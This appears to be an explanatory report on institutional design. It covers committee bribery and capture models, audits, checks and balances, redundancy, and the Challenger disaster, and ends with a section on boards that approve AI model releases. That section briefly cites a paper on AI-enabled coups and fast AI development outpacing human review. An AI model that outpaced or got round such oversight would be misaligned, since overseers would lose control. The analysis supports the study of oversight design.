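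Higher stakes can improve an official's conduct too. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials are less likely to pander on important decisions, because they care more about being remembered for them. An official who follows public opinion on parking charges may defy it over a war. But the model assumes the value of keeping the job stays the same. If one unpopular decision could end a career or bring down a government, the temptation to pander also grows.

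Poor officials are harder to identify when decisions are rare. Suppose a careful official causes a disaster in 1 per cent of decisions and a careless one in 5 per cent, and an observer initially thinks an official is equally likely to be either. After ten decisions without a disaster, the chance that the official is the careful one is still only 60 per cent. After 100 it would be 98 per cent, but few heads of government make 100 decisions of that kind. Removing officials after poor results is therefore least useful for the most important decisions, because the first clear sign of incompetence may be a disaster.

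The right amount of checking also depends on the stakes. In Punjab, the approval system added roughly 9 or 10 per cent to the price of everyday goods, which is a lot to pay to protect against small frauds. At the same rate, checking a decision worth 100 would cost about 9. If a mistake in that decision could lose 100,000, the check would cover its cost by preventing one such loss in about 11,000 decisions. But the check has to be able to catch the mistake, and an accountant who looks for missing signatures can delay a reactor's approval for a year without noticing that its design is unsafe.

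## When can a committee be bought or captured?

A check also fails if someone can buy the people who carry it out. A decision-making body is captured when an outside interest, or the person it should check, controls it. FIFA, the governing body of world football, chose Russia and Qatar to host the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, and allegations of bribery and vote-rigging led to the indictment of several top officials. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) mentions this case and others like it.

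*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a committee can be cheaper to buy than a single official, and may cost almost nothing. Giving a decision to a group is therefore not a reliable protection against bribery, even though five bribes would seem to cost more than one.

### How to buy five votes for almost nothing

Suppose a company wants a five-member board to approve a dangerous product by majority vote. Each member would lose 10 if the product were approved, so all five intend to vote no. The company promises each member 11 for a yes vote that changes the outcome (a pivotal vote) and 0.01 for a yes vote that doesn't. The table shows a member's payoffs.

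| Other members voting yes | If this member votes no | If this member votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the proposal fails anyway) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 (this vote decides) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 (the proposal passes anyway) | −10 | −9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five vote yes. Any one of them could have voted no without changing the result, so no vote was pivotal. The company pays 0.05 in total, while the members lose 50 between them. The company would have had to pay more than 10 to a single official who disliked the product as much as each member does. The members could agree beforehand to refuse, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

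The company needs one more yes vote than the rule requires, so that no single vote is pivotal. If the board required four approvals, five yes votes would still be enough. Under a unanimity rule, each of the five members could have blocked the proposal, so the company owes each of them 11 when it passes.

Dal Bó thinks this may help explain why some interest groups seem to get political favours so cheaply, and cites American data in which the groups' benefits averaged around 10,000 times their spending. But some politicians may have supported those policies anyway.

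### What makes the votes expensive again

The scheme works only if the members believe the company's promise. If exactly three voted yes, all three would be pivotal and the company would owe 33, possibly more than the approval is worth to it. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) found that doubts about such promises can weaken the outsider, and that a reputation for wealth can save it money.

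The price also rises if the company cannot base a member's payment on how the others voted. If it can pay only for a member's own vote, or only for the final outcome, it has to compensate three members in full, which costs about 30.

Members may also dislike voting for a bad proposal, whatever the outcome, because of their conscience or reputation. If each member would need 4 to make up for voting yes, the company has to pay that much to at least four members, so that none of them is pivotal. It then pays about 16 in total.

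Members could protect themselves with a binding contract under which anyone who voted yes paid the others a large fine. Few committees could enforce such a contract, though Dal Bó suggests that a disciplined political party can do something similar for legislators.

Another protection is to let the committee vote secretly, after hearing the offers but before the main vote, on whether to require unanimity. Members who expect to lose 10 under majority rule have good reason to support the switch, so the company must pay enough of them to prevent it. If the switch needs all five votes, the company only has to pay one member about 10. If it needs three, the company has to pay three members about 30 in total. If any single member can demand the switch, the company has to pay all five about 50 in total, but this rule also lets any member veto good proposals.

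### Does a larger committee cost more to buy?

Under Dal Bó's original assumptions, the committee's size makes no difference, because the company could buy 50 members as cheaply as five. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) assumes instead that the buyer can reward only a member's own vote, and that members do not know how strongly their colleagues oppose the proposal.

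In their main example, two of three members must approve. Each member's loss if the proposal passes lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only that member knows it. A member whose loss is v accepts a bribe b if

b > v · π

where π is the chance that the member's vote will decide the outcome. Suppose everyone accepts if their loss is below some cut-off v. A member is then pivotal when exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For members with losses above the cut-off to keep refusing, b must equal 2v²(1 − v), and that expression is never greater than 8/27. If the buyer offers all three members slightly more than 8/27, everyone accepts, at a total cost of about 0.89. Bribing only two members would cost 2, because each would be pivotal and might have a loss as high as 1. For the same reason, a lone official would cost 1.

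With losses spread in this way, Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formulas give these costs for larger committees:

| Members | Cost if two-thirds must approve | Cost under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 6 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 30 |

Under the two-thirds rule, buying a committee with ten times as many members costs only about three and a half times as much. Members care about the outcome, but in a larger committee each is less likely to affect it, so each can be bought for less. Under unanimity, the cost rises in proportion to the committee's size.

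Extra members protect the committee so well in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model mainly because approval must be unanimous. Every expert in the model knows exactly how good a project is, so a second expert adds no information. Experts differ in how much they value a bribe compared with the public good, and the outsider offering the bribes does not know who values them most. With more members, the outsider has to divide the money among more people, and the committee is more likely to include someone who is hard to corrupt and can block the project.

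In one of their examples, a committee of five is enough to make bribery unprofitable. Each member gets a fifth of the money, and the least corruptible of the five is on average a fifth as corruptible as a typical expert. A given sum therefore has a twenty-fifth of the effect on that member that it would have on a typical expert deciding alone. If all the experts were equally corruptible, the committee would need 25 members.

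In *On the buyability of voting bodies*, Morgan and Várdy (2011) agree that a larger body is harder for a single interest group to buy, but find that it can be easier to buy when two groups compete. In *Sequential legislative lobbying*, Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) use a similar model to show that the group that moves first makes an offer only if it can deter any counter-offer.

The size of the committee can then matter. Suppose each member would lose 10 by voting yes. A company would spend up to 600 to win approval, and an opponent, who bids first, would spend up to 900 to prevent it. On a committee of three, the company needs two votes. If the opponent promises each member 290 to vote no, for a total of 870, the company would have to pay 300 per vote, which takes its full 600. On a committee of five, the company needs three votes, so the opponent would have to promise each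 member 190, for a total of 950. Because that exceeds its limit, the opponent offers nothing, and the company buys three votes for about 30.

The opponent has to protect every member because the company can pick the cheapest majority. But if the company would spend only 60, protecting a committee of three would cost the opponent 60, and protecting a committee of five would cost 50. A larger committee is therefore riskier only when the stakes are high compared with the members' own objections.

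### What resistance to bribery costs

Unanimity appears to have no drawback in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model because its experts never make mistakes. When members judge imperfectly, as in the models of honest error, requiring unanimity can block many good proposals. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Safety Nets against Corruption*, consider both bribery and honest error in a committee of two. Each member has evidence that is right with probability p and gains 1 from a correct decision, and the outsider can pay them only if the proposal passes. If the evidence conflicts, approval is slightly better for society, so without bribery it is better to require only one member's approval.

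When p is 0.9, the outsider buys the one-approval committee if its stake in the decision is at least 2.4. Under unanimity it has to bribe both members, and does so only if its stake is at least 3.2. Unanimity is therefore better when the stake is between 2.4 and 3.2. Below 2.4, nobody takes a bribe, and unanimity wastes information because one member always approves and leaves the decision to the other. Above 3.2, the outsider buys the committee under either rule.

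Unanimity loses this advantage if the evidence is poor. When p is 0.6, the outsider would buy the unanimous committee once the stake reached 0.8, but would buy the one-approval committee only once it reached about 1.5. Members who do not trust their evidence will ignore it for a small bribe. Felgenhauer and Grüner's formulas imply that unanimity resists bribery better only if each member is right more than about 82 per cent of the time. A designer who wants vetoes to prevent corruption therefore also needs competent members.

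### Secret votes, public votes and anonymous members

A secret ballot prevents the company from basing payments on how each member voted. In the board of five, this raises the cost of capture from almost nothing to about 30. The protection works only while members cannot prove how they voted. Publishing the number of yes votes weakens it, because an outsider may be able to tie payments to the count.

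Public voting, on the other hand, lets people punish members who vote badly. Suppose members lose 4 if the public removes them from office. With public votes, only those who approved a bad proposal lose their seats, and by the earlier calculation the company can buy the board for 16. With secret votes, the public cannot tell who was responsible and replaces everyone. The company must then compensate three members for losing 10 and 4 each, a total of 42. Public votes are as expensive to buy as secret ones only if a member loses at least 30 when removed from office.

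Dal Bó still favours public votes in legislatures if members strongly fear losing their seats, because voters can then remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones. This assumes that the public can recognise a bad vote; otherwise, publicity encourages the pandering that Maskin and Tirole describe. Members who represent particular countries may also give in to pressure from home if votes are public, which is how Dal Bó explains why the European Central Bank kept its votes secret while the Bank of England published its own.

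Morgan and Várdy find that a secret ballot is effective against competing groups but much less so against a single buyer. Dal Bó's figures are consistent with the second point, since the company pays about 30 whether the ballot is secret or public if it can reward only a member's own vote. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2020) finds that a leader who approaches members one at a time can buy votes for almost nothing by promising to pay only if the policy passes.

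An institution can also hide who the members are. The table applies Name-Correa and Yildirim's formulas to their example of five members deciding unanimously.

| Arrangement | Members needed to deter bribery |
|---|---|
| The outsider knows the members' names | 5 |
| The outsider knows only that they come from a pool of 12 | 3 |
| The outsider can also threaten members with harm as costly to itself as the approval is valuable | 8 |
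| Members must justify approvals, at a cost three times the project's harm | 3 |
| Members must pay to learn whether the project is good | 25 |

If the members' names are secret, an outsider must bribe everyone who might be on the committee. The institution should still announce how many members there are, because otherwise it would be tempted to appoint fewer, and outsiders would expect it to. Threats are harder to deter than bribes because an outsider who gets its way never has to carry them out. The last row reflects the free-riding problem discussed earlier, in which only one member studies the project and the others approve it, leaving the decision to that person. The uninformed members are still useful because the outsider cannot tell which member to bribe.

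Random selection, like anonymity, can make bribery harder. In Olympic figure skating and boxing, a computer has chosen which judges' marks would count, so a briber could not be sure of paying the right judge. The protection was incomplete, since officials removed several boxing referees and judges during the 2016 Games after suspicious results. Anonymity also makes it harder for the public to hold members responsible or notice who appointed them.

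### Conflict-of-interest rules and rotation

A conflict-of-interest rule can also make bribery more expensive. If one of the five board members owns shares in the company and would vote yes without a bribe, a company that can offer only simple bribes needs to buy two more votes, at a cost of 20 instead of 30. Replacing the shareholder with an independent member raises the cost back to 30.

Such a rule would do little against the company's original offer, which bought five independent members for 0.05. An investigator who looked for unexplained income would find almost none, so the rule should make members report offers as well as payments. The earlier version of *Bribing Voters* makes the related point that a higher salary may not protect a committee, even though it should make a lone official more expensive to corrupt by giving the official more to lose.

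Rotation also seems weak against promises of this kind, because they work even on members attending their first meeting. The company's own record makes the promises believable, and Dal Bó suggests that a corporation could build such a record over decades while the membership of a legislature changes. Rotation should help more against influence that grows slowly, such as friendship or an exchange of favours. But it also makes members need another job sooner, and Name-Correa and Yildirim list future employment among the common inducements. A rotation rule therefore needs limits on where members can work afterwards.

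Frequent rotation also gives more power to whoever makes the appointments. If five members serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, and a hostile appointer can fill a majority in three years. With ten-year terms, this would take about six years.

### Choosing all the members

The protections described so far are designed for members who would refuse a bad proposal unless bribed or threatened. Someone who controls appointments can instead choose members who want to accept it. Two friendly appointees on the board of five would reduce the cost of simple bribes from 30 to 10, and three would reduce it to zero. A secret ballot then protects the arrangement by hiding how each member voted. A unanimity rule helps for longer, because one independent member can block a proposal, but it fails once the appointer has filled every seat.

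Name-Correa and Yildirim avoid this problem by assuming that the person who appoints the experts shares the public's aims. Where that is doubtful, an institution could draw members by lot from a pool of qualified people. If 20 of 100 candidates favour the company, a random draw of five gives it a majority about 5 per cent of the time, and all five seats about once in 5,000 draws. But somebody has to decide who is qualified. If an appointer filled 60 of the 100 places with candidates who favour the company, it would get a majority 69 per cent of the time, and the draw would still look fair. An institution could also split the appointments among bodies with different interests, but this works only if those bodies stay independent of one another.

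Replacing a captured body may not help for long. In 1975 the United States replaced its Atomic Energy Commission, which critics thought too favourable to the nuclear industry, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2007 Barack Obama said that the new commission had become captive to the industries it regulated, though this was a remark from his presidential campaign and not a finding.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

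Most of this evidence comes from models, because bribery is hard to observe. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured theft directly through a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road under a national programme, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken randomly selected 283 villages and told them before construction began that their project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would read out the results at an open village meeting.

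To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from each finished road and estimated the quantity of sand, rock and gravel in it. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure the normal loss and allowed for it.

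On average, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points, and the working-paper version found that the saving more than justified the audits' cost. This is strong evidence that outside checks can reduce corruption even where it is common and the auditors might take bribes.

But almost 20 per cent of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Most of the auditors' findings concerned faulty procedures and could not have proved a crime. In the audited villages, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a form of corruption the audits did not catch.

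Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. The officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided whom to invite. A head could therefore fill a meeting with supporters. Usually only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults came. In some villages Olken's team distributed hundreds of extra invitations, and in others they added anonymous comment forms.

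The invitations increased meeting attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither they nor the comment forms significantly reduced the total amount missing. Extra invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their pay, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the spending and in which no one had a particular personal stake. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out, which kept village officials from giving them mainly to their supporters. Even a well-attended meeting was a weak check when the people under scrutiny could influence who took part.

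The experiment is a better guide to theft than to vote buying. An engineer can dig up a road and compare it with the receipts, but a committee's decision leaves no comparable evidence. If members approved a proposal because they were promised a payment that never had to be made, auditors would find nothing wrong in their accounts.

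## What do checks and balances prevent, and what do they cost?

Checks and balances let separate bodies with different interests block or review one another's decisions. One purpose is to protect against corruption, since an outsider who has bribed one body still gets nothing if a second body has to agree and refuses. Madison hoped that rivalry between these bodies would make up for bad motives. Economists have since modelled when it does, and found that some ways of dividing power leave the public worse off than a single ruler would.

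### How two bodies can restrain each other

The best-known model comes from *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1996). In the model, politicians know what public services cost and voters do not, so politicians can keep some of the tax money for themselves. Economists call this money rents. Elections limit rents, but a simplified example shows why voters cannot insist on complete honesty.

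Suppose a government raises 100 a year and one official controls all of it. The official can take the whole 100 and lose the next election, or take a smaller, fixed amount every year and keep the job. If the official values each year's income at 80 per cent of the previous year's, taking the fixed amount every year is worth five times that amount today. Voters therefore have to let the official take 20 a year, because an official allowed less would do better to take all 100 and lose the election.

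Now suppose an executive and a legislature can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Either body can take whatever the other leaves, so voters have to make restraint worthwhile for both. That requires 5r = 100 − r for each body, so each takes about 17 a year and the public loses 33 instead of 20. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), warns of this common pool problem, in which several parties draw on one fund and none bears the full cost of what it takes. Brennan and Hamlin (1994), in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*, also find that dividing government by function can work systematically against voters.

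Requiring both bodies to agree removes the extra loss. Neither can empty the treasury alone, and they will agree to empty it together only if both gain. If their ordinary rents add up to 20 a year, keeping their jobs is worth 100 to them in total, so no division of a stolen 100 can make both better off. But this only returns the loss to its level under one official. To reduce it further, the bodies also need conflicting interests.

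One way to create a conflict is to let one politician propose the tax and another propose how to spend it. *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy* (Acemoglu, 2022) explains a later version of the model, in which three groups of citizens each elect one legislator and any proposal needs two votes. The table applies its formulas to politicians who value the next period at 80 per cent of the present one.

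| Out of a national income of 100 | One proposal for the whole budget | Separate proposals for tax and spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 100 | 48 |
| Politicians' rents | 27 | 13 |
| Public goods and favours to one group | 73 | 35 |
| Left with taxpayers | 0 | 52 |

When one legislator proposes the whole budget, that legislator's voters want high taxes because they get the favours that the taxes pay for. In the model, the tax reaches 100 per cent, but only because the model ignores the harm that high taxes do to the economy. When one legislator proposes the tax and another then proposes the spending, the first legislator's voters gain nothing from a high rate, so they reward restraint. Politicians' rents fall by half but do not disappear, because politicians who earned nothing from office would take everything once and leave.

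The drawback is less money for public services. Legislators in this model already provide too few public goods, since the proposer counts only the benefit to one group, and separate proposals can reduce the supply further. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (2000), in which Persson and colleagues present this version, finds the opposite trade-off in parliamentary systems, where politicians keep more for themselves but the shortage of public goods is smaller.

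Checks can also reveal information. An executive might say that a bridge will cost 100 when it will cost 80. A legislature that knows the true cost, and would get none of the extra 20, has good reason to refuse.

All of this fails if the two bodies want the same thing. In American states, one party sometimes controls the governorship and another the legislature, which makes their interests more likely to conflict. *Political and Judicial Checks on Corruption* (Alt and Lassen, 2005) compared such states with others, using a survey of journalists who covered state government and rated its corruption from 1 to 7. States with divided government were rated less corrupt. So were states that elected their supreme court judges, especially where one party controlled both other branches. Alt and Lassen reason that corruption hurts almost all voters, so a judge who answers to voters has a motive to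 punish it. But the ratings are opinions, and voters who dislike corruption may both split their votes between parties and demand cleaner officials.

Conflict between the branches can also make government less competent. In *Making Rules Credible*, Streb and Torrens (2009) study governments that borrow before elections to look more capable than they are. Requiring the legislature to approve new debt prevents this only if an opposing party controls the legislature and can make the executive obey the budget. But divided government forces the most competent party to share power with a less competent one, so voters have to choose between limiting this borrowing and letting the most competent party govern alone.

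### Why voters may remove checks

In December 1999, 72 per cent of voters in a Venezuelan referendum approved a constitution that replaced a two-chamber legislature with a single chamber and gave the president more power. Constitutions that strengthened the president also won 64 per cent of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 per cent in Bolivia in 2009. These results are puzzling if checks simply reduce what politicians can take.

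*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) offers an explanation. In its model, a poor majority elects a president who partly shares its interests and will tax incomes to redistribute money to the poor. A rich minority would like to bribe the president to redistribute less, and is organised enough to do so with probability q.

A president without checks takes a rent, R, and gives the remaining revenue to the poor. The president prefers this division, so any bribe large enough to change it would cost the rich more than they would gain. A president under checks gets no rent, because the legislature would take any money set aside for politicians, so even a modest bribe is attractive, and the rich can afford it.

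Suppose tax revenue is 100 and R is 20. Without checks, the poor get 80 whatever the rich do. With checks, they get 100 if the rich are not organised. If the rich are organised and the president cares mainly about money, the poor get nothing. On average they get 100 × (1 − q), so they do better without checks when

q > R / total tax revenue

which is 0.2 in this example. If the president cares more about the poor, the rich can buy only part of the redistribution, and q has to be higher before voters prefer to remove the checks.

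The rich therefore gain from becoming better organised only until q passes the threshold, when voters remove the checks that made the president cheap to bribe. Independent courts can prevent this. If an incorruptible court has a 50 per cent chance of being able to stop a bribe, a q of 0.3 falls to an effective 0.15, and voters in the example keep the checks. Anyone designing institutions to limit what officials can take for themselves should also limit what outsiders can offer them.

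In all three countries, presidents argued that a rich oligarchy controlled politicians and the legislature, which fits the model. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the presidents did not say in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to buy. Voters may simply have trusted a popular leader. The model also covers only one term, so it leaves out the danger that a president without checks will rig the next election. Including that danger would make removing checks less attractive, perhaps much less.

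### The power to start and the power to stop

Alt and Lassen distinguish separation of powers, which divides the work of proposing and carrying out policies, from checks, which let one body block another. The difference matters when a single action can harm everyone, as in the earlier example of five laboratories that could each release a virus. Letting each laboratory stop a release, rather than start one, would reduce the danger.

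Suppose each body approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, as in the earlier examples, and judges independently. The last column shows how high the stakes ratio β has to be before the latest veto does more good than harm.

| Bodies that must all approve | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Latest veto is worthwhile if β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | – |
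| 2 | 64% | 9% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 51% | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.8% | 5.4 |

Each added veto has fewer bad proposals left to stop, so it is justified only when the stakes are higher. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that a president's veto was worth the loss of "a few good laws." In the table, a second body's veto blocks 16 of every 100 good proposals, so the loss may be larger than Hamilton suggested.

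A requirement that makes a law hard to pass also makes it hard to repeal. Stephenson argues that this can encourage extreme laws. Suppose a party briefly controls every branch of government and could pass a law worth 10 a year to its supporters, but doing so would bring a political loss of 25. If the next government can repeal the law after two years, the law is worth only 20 and the party does not pass it. If its opponents will need ten years to win control of every branch, the law is worth 100 and the party passes it. Vetoes may therefore produce long periods of inactivity with occasional bursts of extreme legislation. Stephenson's model does not show whether this effect is usually larger than the moderating effect of having to compromise.

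Vetoes therefore protect the status quo, whether or not it is safe. If a factory is already releasing poison, a rule that three bodies must agree to any change makes the poisoning harder to stop. A designer who wants caution may need to give somebody a separate power to halt an activity that has begun. For example, a nuclear reactor might need the approval of three inspectors to open, while any one of them could shut it down. This arrangement makes needless shutdowns more likely. If each inspector independently orders one in 5 per cent of years, three inspectors will cause at least one in about 14 per cent of years.

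### When doing nothing is dangerous

Delay does little harm when a legislature is considering a new public holiday, but a lot when a disease is spreading. If cases double every three days, they grow about 25-fold during a two-week review. Bank runs and invasions can also move faster than a decision that needs several approvals. In such cases, refusing or failing to decide in time may do as much harm as a wrong approval.

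Emergency powers deal with this by letting one person act immediately, with review afterwards. This reduces false refusals and increases false approvals, which is reasonable if a court or legislature can undo the action later. It is much riskier if the emergency measure weakens the body that would review it.

Deadlines let reviewers keep their veto but limit how long they can delay. The constitutions that Ecuador and Peru adopted in 1979, Brazil in 1988 and Paraguay in 1992 let presidents submit urgent bills on which the legislature must vote within a set time. A designer also has to decide what happens if the reviewers miss the deadline. If the proposal then passes, the executive can submit forty urgent bills at once, and the worst one may pass unread. If it fails instead, the reviewers can still block it by doing nothing.

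A sunset clause makes a power expire unless somebody renews it, so opponents can end the power by blocking renewal instead of winning a vote for repeal. But this achieves little if the legislature supports the person with the power, as happened in Venezuela. In 2000, President Hugo Chávez obtained the right to rule by decree for one year. The legislature, which his supporters controlled, renewed the power for 18 months in 2007 and again in December 2010.

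A designer can make emergency powers progressively harder to renew. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and later ones need 60 per cent. A minority of just over 40 per cent can therefore end a prolonged emergency by refusing to extend it, but cannot stop the government from acting in the first few weeks.

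### Redundancy and the Challenger disaster

Separate bodies can also catch one another's honest mistakes. Engineers use the term redundancy for having two or more people or devices do the same job, so that one can fail without causing an accident. The political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication could make government more reliable. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, added that the benefit depends on which mistake the organisation wants to avoid.

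NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or cancel a launch that would have gone well. As in Sah and Stiglitz's comparison, a hierarchy makes unsafe launches rarer and a polyarchy makes needless cancellations rarer. In Heimann's account, political pressure over costs and delays led NASA to focus on avoiding cancellations, and its protection against unsafe launches weakened.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the dispute.

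The launch formally had to pass several levels of review, but senior reviewers relied on what those below them reported, so their approvals added little independent judgement. The managers also seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe, when normally they would need proof that it was safe. When the evidence is weak, that change alone can turn a refusal into an approval. After the accident, NASA became far more cautious and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months.

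The joint itself had two rubber rings so that one could hold if the other failed, but cold weather stiffened both. Suppose each ring fails once in 100 launches. If the failures are independent, both rings fail together once in 10,000 launches. If cold also makes both fail once in 1,000 launches, the joint fails about eleven times as often as designers who assumed independence would expect.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

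Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, made a more general case against relying on backups. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he asked whether posting more guards at nuclear sites would make them safer. An additional guard can help fight off attackers, but might also be working for them. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a force of ten has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 100 has almost a 10 per cent chance. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her.

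Sagan also thought that extra safeguards can change how people behave. Guards may pay less attention when they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. In an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan warned that backups can hide faults. For instance, if a backup pump starts automatically, operators may not notice that the main pump has broken and that they no longer have a spare.

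Reviewers who rely on one another can do worse than a single reviewer, even if they are all honest and able. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a model in which several bodies with vetoes each examine a proposal closely only some of the time. Suppose a lone reviewer examines every proposal and catches 90 per cent of serious faults. If two reviewers each examine a random half of the proposals, and each catches 90 per cent of the serious faults in that half, together they catch only about 70 per cent of the total.

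A designer could give each reviewer a separate subject, so that the person responsible for a reactor's cooling system can't assume somebody else has checked it. But then nobody would catch that person's mistakes. The designer could instead plant known faults in some proposals and see who finds them. This keeps the overlapping reviews and reveals who has stopped looking, but it works only for faults the designer can already imagine.

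### Vermeule's case against one-sided precaution

In *The Constitution of Risk*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2014) brings these problems together by comparing constitutional design with the regulation of health and environmental risks. Many constitutional arguments are precautionary. They single out one political danger, such as tyranny, and call for strong protection against it even if it is unlikely. Hume's knave principle is an example. Vermeule objects that the protection often creates or worsens other dangers, which the designer should also take into account.

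A ban on permanent armies, for example, makes a military coup less likely but a successful invasion more likely. Suppose the ban reduces the chance of a coup from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but raises the chance of conquest from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. If either disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the ban prevents 5 units of expected harm and adds 10, yet someone who looked only at coups would still recommend it.

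Precautions can also increase the risk they target. Stephenson cites scholars who argue that a legislature with many internal vetoes is too slow to resist a president who acts alone, so dividing lawmaking power more finely on paper may concentrate it in practice. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, checks on the president lead voters to choose a president without any checks. Vermeule adds that some precautions fail to restrain the people they target, and that it may be better to correct some abuses after they happen.

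Vermeule proposes instead that designers weigh all the relevant risks and accept some chance of abuse where preventing it would do too much harm. They can still give extra weight to irreversible disasters, as long as they do so for disasters caused by too little government power as well as too much. Precaution is a clear guide when one option risks permanent tyranny and the other only a delayed budget, but it can't settle the choice when a government with too much power might never give it up and one with too little might not survive a war.

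Weighing risks requires judgement, and the people judging may be the ones who want more power. A president who can stay in office whenever the benefits outweigh the dangers will usually conclude that they do. A fixed term limit gives a bad president less room to argue for staying, though it will sometimes remove a good one. Designers can reduce this problem by weighing the risks when they write the rule, before they know who will hold the office, and leaving officials little room to weigh them again.

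## What changes when the decision is about advanced AI?

A board that approves AI models can fail in the same three ways as a court or a ministry. But the best protection depends on the stakes, the time available and how independently the members judge, and advanced AI can change all three. The simplest starting point is to compare four designs in which people decide without help from AI.

### Four ways to approve a model

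To release an AI model, a company could need approval from one person, a majority of five people, four of five people, or a majority in each of two three-person bodies chosen by different appointers. The table shows the share of dangerous AI models that each design would approve in the voting model used earlier for honest error.

| Dangerous models approved | One person | Three of five | Four of five | Two bodies of three |
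|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 30% | 16% | 3% | 5% |
| Incompetence | 50% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Each member has a 10% chance of being corrupt | 37% | 27% | 7% | 10% |
| One appointer controls a whole body | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

In the first row, members approve 80 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. Incompetent members can barely tell the two apart, so they approve 60 per cent of safe models and 50 per cent of dangerous ones. A corrupt member approves everything, and the other members in that row make honest errors. In the last row, someone who wants the release has chosen every member of one body. The figures are invented and assume that members judge independently, so the table illustrates how the designs differ but is not a prediction of how any real board would perform.

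The stricter designs have a cost in safe models refused:

| Safe models refused | One person | Three of five | Four of five | Two bodies of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 20% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Incompetence | 40% | 32% | 66% | 58% |
| Each member has a 10% chance of being corrupt | 18% | 4% | 22% | 16% |
| One appointer controls a whole body | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The four-of-five rule is the safest design against honest error, incompetence and scattered corruption, but it gives no protection once one person has chosen all five members. The two bodies are slightly less safe against the first three failures but far safer in the last case, because the second body still judges for itself. They also refuse fewer safe models, as long as neither body is captured.

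When members are incompetent, a majority of five approves as many dangerous models as one person does. Stricter designs approve fewer mainly because they refuse most models, safe or dangerous. Approval by four of five incompetent members is only 1.8 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, whereas approval by four honest and able members would give odds of 24 to 1.

The tables assume that corrupt members always want approval. A rival company that wanted refusals could block every release by controlling only one of the two bodies.

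### Permanent harm and less time to decide

Which of these designs is best depends on the stakes ratio, β, which is the expected harm from dangerous models divided by the expected benefit from safe ones. With honest and able members, a simple majority is best if β is below about 1.2, the two bodies are best from there to about 4, and four of five is best from 4 to 24. Above 24, refusing every model would be better than using any of the four designs.

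With AI, β can exceed that limit because some releases are permanent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Suppose a dangerous model does the same amount of harm every day, and β is 1 if the company would withdraw it after ten days. If the company instead let people download the model and they used it for 1,000 days, β would be 100. A safe model would stay available either way, so its benefit would not change.

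If β is 100, requiring all six members of the two bodies to approve would be better than refusing every model, but it would reject 74 per cent of safe ones. A trial release that the company can reverse may be better still, since it lowers β without requiring anyone to judge more accurately. A reversible trial matters even more when members are incompetent, because a unanimous vote by five such members favours a model by only 2.5 to 1. If β is 10, no voting rule for those five can justify an approval.

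AI may also leave less time for discussion. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that an advanced system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. If such systems were developing the next model, then even at the lower speed they could do fourteen months' thinking while a board spent two weeks reviewing the current one. The developer might replace the current model before the board finished discussing it.

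A board pressed for time might cancel its second meeting and so miss facts that only one member knows. AI can speed up testing, but the members still read and talk at human speed. They could save time by agreeing in advance which test results would rule out a release, although this helps only with dangers they can foresee.

### When everyone asks the same AI

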